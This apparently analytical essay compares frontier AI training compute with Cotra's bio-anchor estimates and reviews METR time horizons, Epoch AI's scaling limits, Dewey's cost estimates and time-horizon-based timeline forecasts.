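In physical FLOP, frontier training compute has reached Cotra's lifetime estimate of 1e27 and is a factor of 10,000 below her short-horizon estimate of 1e31. In effective compute, it is well past the lifetime estimate at all three rates of algorithmic progress. It is still a factor of 14 below the short-horizon estimate at 3x a year, but has passed that estimate at 6x.

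If developers exceed an estimate without producing transformative AI, the estimate was probably too low, assuming they had a reasonable idea of what to train. This counts heavily against the lifetime estimate, even after Cotra's adjustment to 1e28 FLOP. It also counts against the Direct Approach's lowest figures, such as the 1.2e25 FLOP for very weak judges. Andy Jones thought a model trained with a thousand times GPT-3's compute might obviously beat people at a wide range of economic activities, but Grok 4 used 1,600 times GPT-3's compute and did not.

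The lack of a transformative system so far is weak evidence about the higher estimates. Removing all the probability below the frontier's effective compute would raise Cotra's median from 1e35 FLOP to between 5e35 and 6e36. Even this adjustment is too large, because a model could already be capable enough while its economic effects take years to appear. Axios reports that Brockman told reporters he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI.

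### What models at this scale can do

METR tests models on a set of mostly software tasks and fits a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3.6 hours for GPT-5. It later put an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more. In METR's January 2026 table, the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%.

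METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how far the newest models exceed that. Horizons are also much shorter at higher success rates. One forecast in the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* put Mythos's horizon at an 80% success rate at about 3.5 hours.

The companies publish their own measures of automated research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but its own models made the ratings. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

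Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has been doubling roughly every month. This growth shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much they speed up research. In August 2026, 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April, while 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

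These results add to the evidence from agent training that AI can learn to do long tasks without training on equally long ones. For automating AI research, Cotra's long-horizon and evolution estimates look less likely to be right than they did in 2020. They could still be right for a system that must learn unfamiliar professions or run projects lasting years, abilities that METR's tasks don't test.

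*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that METR's results rule out Cotra's shortest horizon, because models can already do tasks that take seconds but aren't AGI. This argument confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's effective horizon length. The short-horizon estimate is wrong only if developers reach the training compute it calls for and the resulting models still aren't transformative.

### How much further training runs can grow

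*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI estimated separately how large a run each physical constraint would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 | OOMs over GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP | +4.5 to +6.0 |
| Power across several sites | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP | +4.8 to +6.8 |
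| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP | +5.5 to +7.2 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP | +5.3 to +8.8 |
| Delays in chips and networks | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP | +7.0 to +8.5 |

The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s that needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. In a later analysis with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI expected the largest runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

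Delays matter because a model's layers run one after another, and each parameter update must finish before the next begins. Developers can use more chips by processing more text per update, but beyond a certain batch size, extra text improves each update very little, so adding chips no longer shortens the run much.

Construction has kept pace so far. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a slower doubling time, nine months, for leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, a site of that size could do 7e27 FLOP in three months, or +4.3 OOMs relative to GPT-3.

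A nine-month training run of 2e29 FLOP would need the equivalent of about 11 million H100s. If capacity doubled every seven months, a single site would reach that size in mid-2028. But the largest site on Epoch AI's list of plans, Meta's Hyperion, would have the equivalent of only 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. That implies a doubling time of about ten months, which would put a site of the required size in 2029.

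Epoch AI finds that the chip capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Training runs can keep growing 5x a year only if the leading companies use a larger share of the world's chips, put a larger share of their own chips into each run, or train for longer. They have room to increase their share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

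Developers have less room to lengthen training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027. Beyond about nine months, a developer does better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. Without longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 2.9x.

Nesov expects training runs to reach 2e28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2e29 in 2031, a little later than Epoch AI forecasts. He expects text to run short. The 2028 model would have less than a quarter of the unique data it could use, and the 2031 model would have a fifteenth. The extra compute would then improve the models less than it would with enough data. Epoch AI's range for available data is higher because it includes images, video and repeated text.

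If developers reach 2e29 FLOP in 2030 and algorithms improve 3x a year, that compute would be worth 1e34 FLOP in 2020 terms (+10.6 OOMs). The slower and faster rates in the earlier table give 3e32 and 1e37. Even at the slower rate, developers would pass Cotra's short-horizon estimate, and at 3x a year they would come within a factor of three of her medium-horizon estimate. They would still fall short of her long-horizon and evolution estimates.

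### Dewey's estimate and the cost of a run

Daniel Dewey estimated affordable compute earlier, in *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021). He considered budgets from $1 billion, about what the Large Hadron Collider costs each year, to $100 billion, on the scale of the Manhattan and Apollo projects. One dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP in 2020, and he expected this to rise to between 1e19 and 1e23. At those rates, the budgets would buy runs of 1e28 to 1e34 FLOP, or +4.5 to +10.5 OOMs. He thought runs large enough to match most human abilities were most clearly plausible for megaprojects 20 to 50 years away.

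Budgets have grown much faster than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The 2025 budget was therefore about $17 billion, for a fleet that averaged perhaps 900,000 H100-equivalents over the year. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI got about 7e17 FLOP per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic or 1.3e18 in 8-bit. At those rates, a run of 1.3e27 FLOP would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, so Dewey's lower budget was probably reached within about five years.

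Physical compute is still below his range because chips have not become as cheap as he assumed they eventually would. But he also assumed no significant improvement in algorithms. Counting that improvement, the frontier is already inside his range, at 9e28 FLOP or more of effective compute.

Dewey estimated that a model with 2e12 to 2e16 parameters would be enough to match the brain on any task lasting up to a second. He thought such a model could handle longer tasks by chaining short steps, much as reasoning models now do. Nesov guesses that the largest 2026 models have about 1e13 total parameters, near the low end of this range. These models still fail at some longer tasks, but that doesn't refute Dewey's estimate, because a model may need more parameters than the low end of his range or better training in how to combine the steps.

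In the historical data Dewey used, the amount of compute a dollar buys grew about tenfold every five to ten years. If that continues, a 2e29 FLOP run in 2030 would cost between $25 billion and $60 billion. Epoch AI finds that final training runs made up about 10% to 23% of research compute spending at three AI companies. A company making such a run might therefore need $100 billion to $600 billion for research compute, not counting the cost of serving its customers.

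Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 at close to $40 billion, growing 4x a year. Reaching the necessary budget is plausible at that growth rate, but depends on revenue and investment keeping up. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers a change in investor sentiment one of the most credible reasons growth might slow, along with regulation and shortages of chips or energy. Substantial automation of AI research could also change the trend.

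### Forecasts that start from time horizons

Many recent forecasts don't start with a fixed FLOP requirement. Developers often keep a model's training compute secret, and GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute. METR measures ability directly. In 2025 the AI Futures Project extended METR's trend to estimate when AI could do the work of the best programmers. The project's forecasts also account for research speeding up as AI takes over more of the work.

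The AI Futures team's range for serious self-improvement includes a time horizon of one month, or about 167 working hours. That is 3.4 doublings from Mythos's 16 hours. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead use a doubling time of about four months. At that pace, reaching one month would take a little over a year. At the older pace of one doubling every 196 days, it would take almost two years.

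Compute still matters in these forecasts because it has driven much of the trend. The AI Futures Project's later model relates time horizons to effective compute, and in that model a shortage of compute for experiments can limit how much AI researchers speed up progress.

We can roughly convert a time horizon back into FLOP. From GPT-4 to Mythos, physical compute rose by 1.8 OOMs if Nesov is right, and algorithms added another 1.4 if they improved 3x a year. The time horizon doubled about eight times over that period, so each doubling took 0.4 OOMs of effective compute. A one-month horizon would then require about 2e31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or +7.8 OOMs. If algorithms improved 2.1x or 6x a year instead, the requirement would be 2e30 or 3e33 FLOP. The 2e31 figure is close to Cotra's short-horizon estimate, but it is for month-long software tasks, not for transforming the economy.

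The blogger titotal criticised the AI Futures Project in 2025 for giving substantial weight to a curve that bends upwards faster than an exponential. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, regardless of how long a task AI needs to handle. The available measurements can't establish whether the trend has this shape.

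*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also cautions that the horizon needed for self-improvement might look very different on METR's graph, because the tests don't correspond exactly to real work. Forecasters have in effect replaced a guess about FLOP with a guess about task length. The new guess affects the forecast date less as long as the trend continues, because at four months per doubling, raising the required horizon tenfold adds only 13 months.

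The trend may not continue, though. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos's abilities might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after some point between 2027 and 2029. If each doubling of the time horizon still took 0.4 OOMs of effective compute and algorithms kept improving at 3x a year, the doubling time would lengthen from about four months to seven. It would lengthen further if the shortage of compute also slowed research on algorithms.
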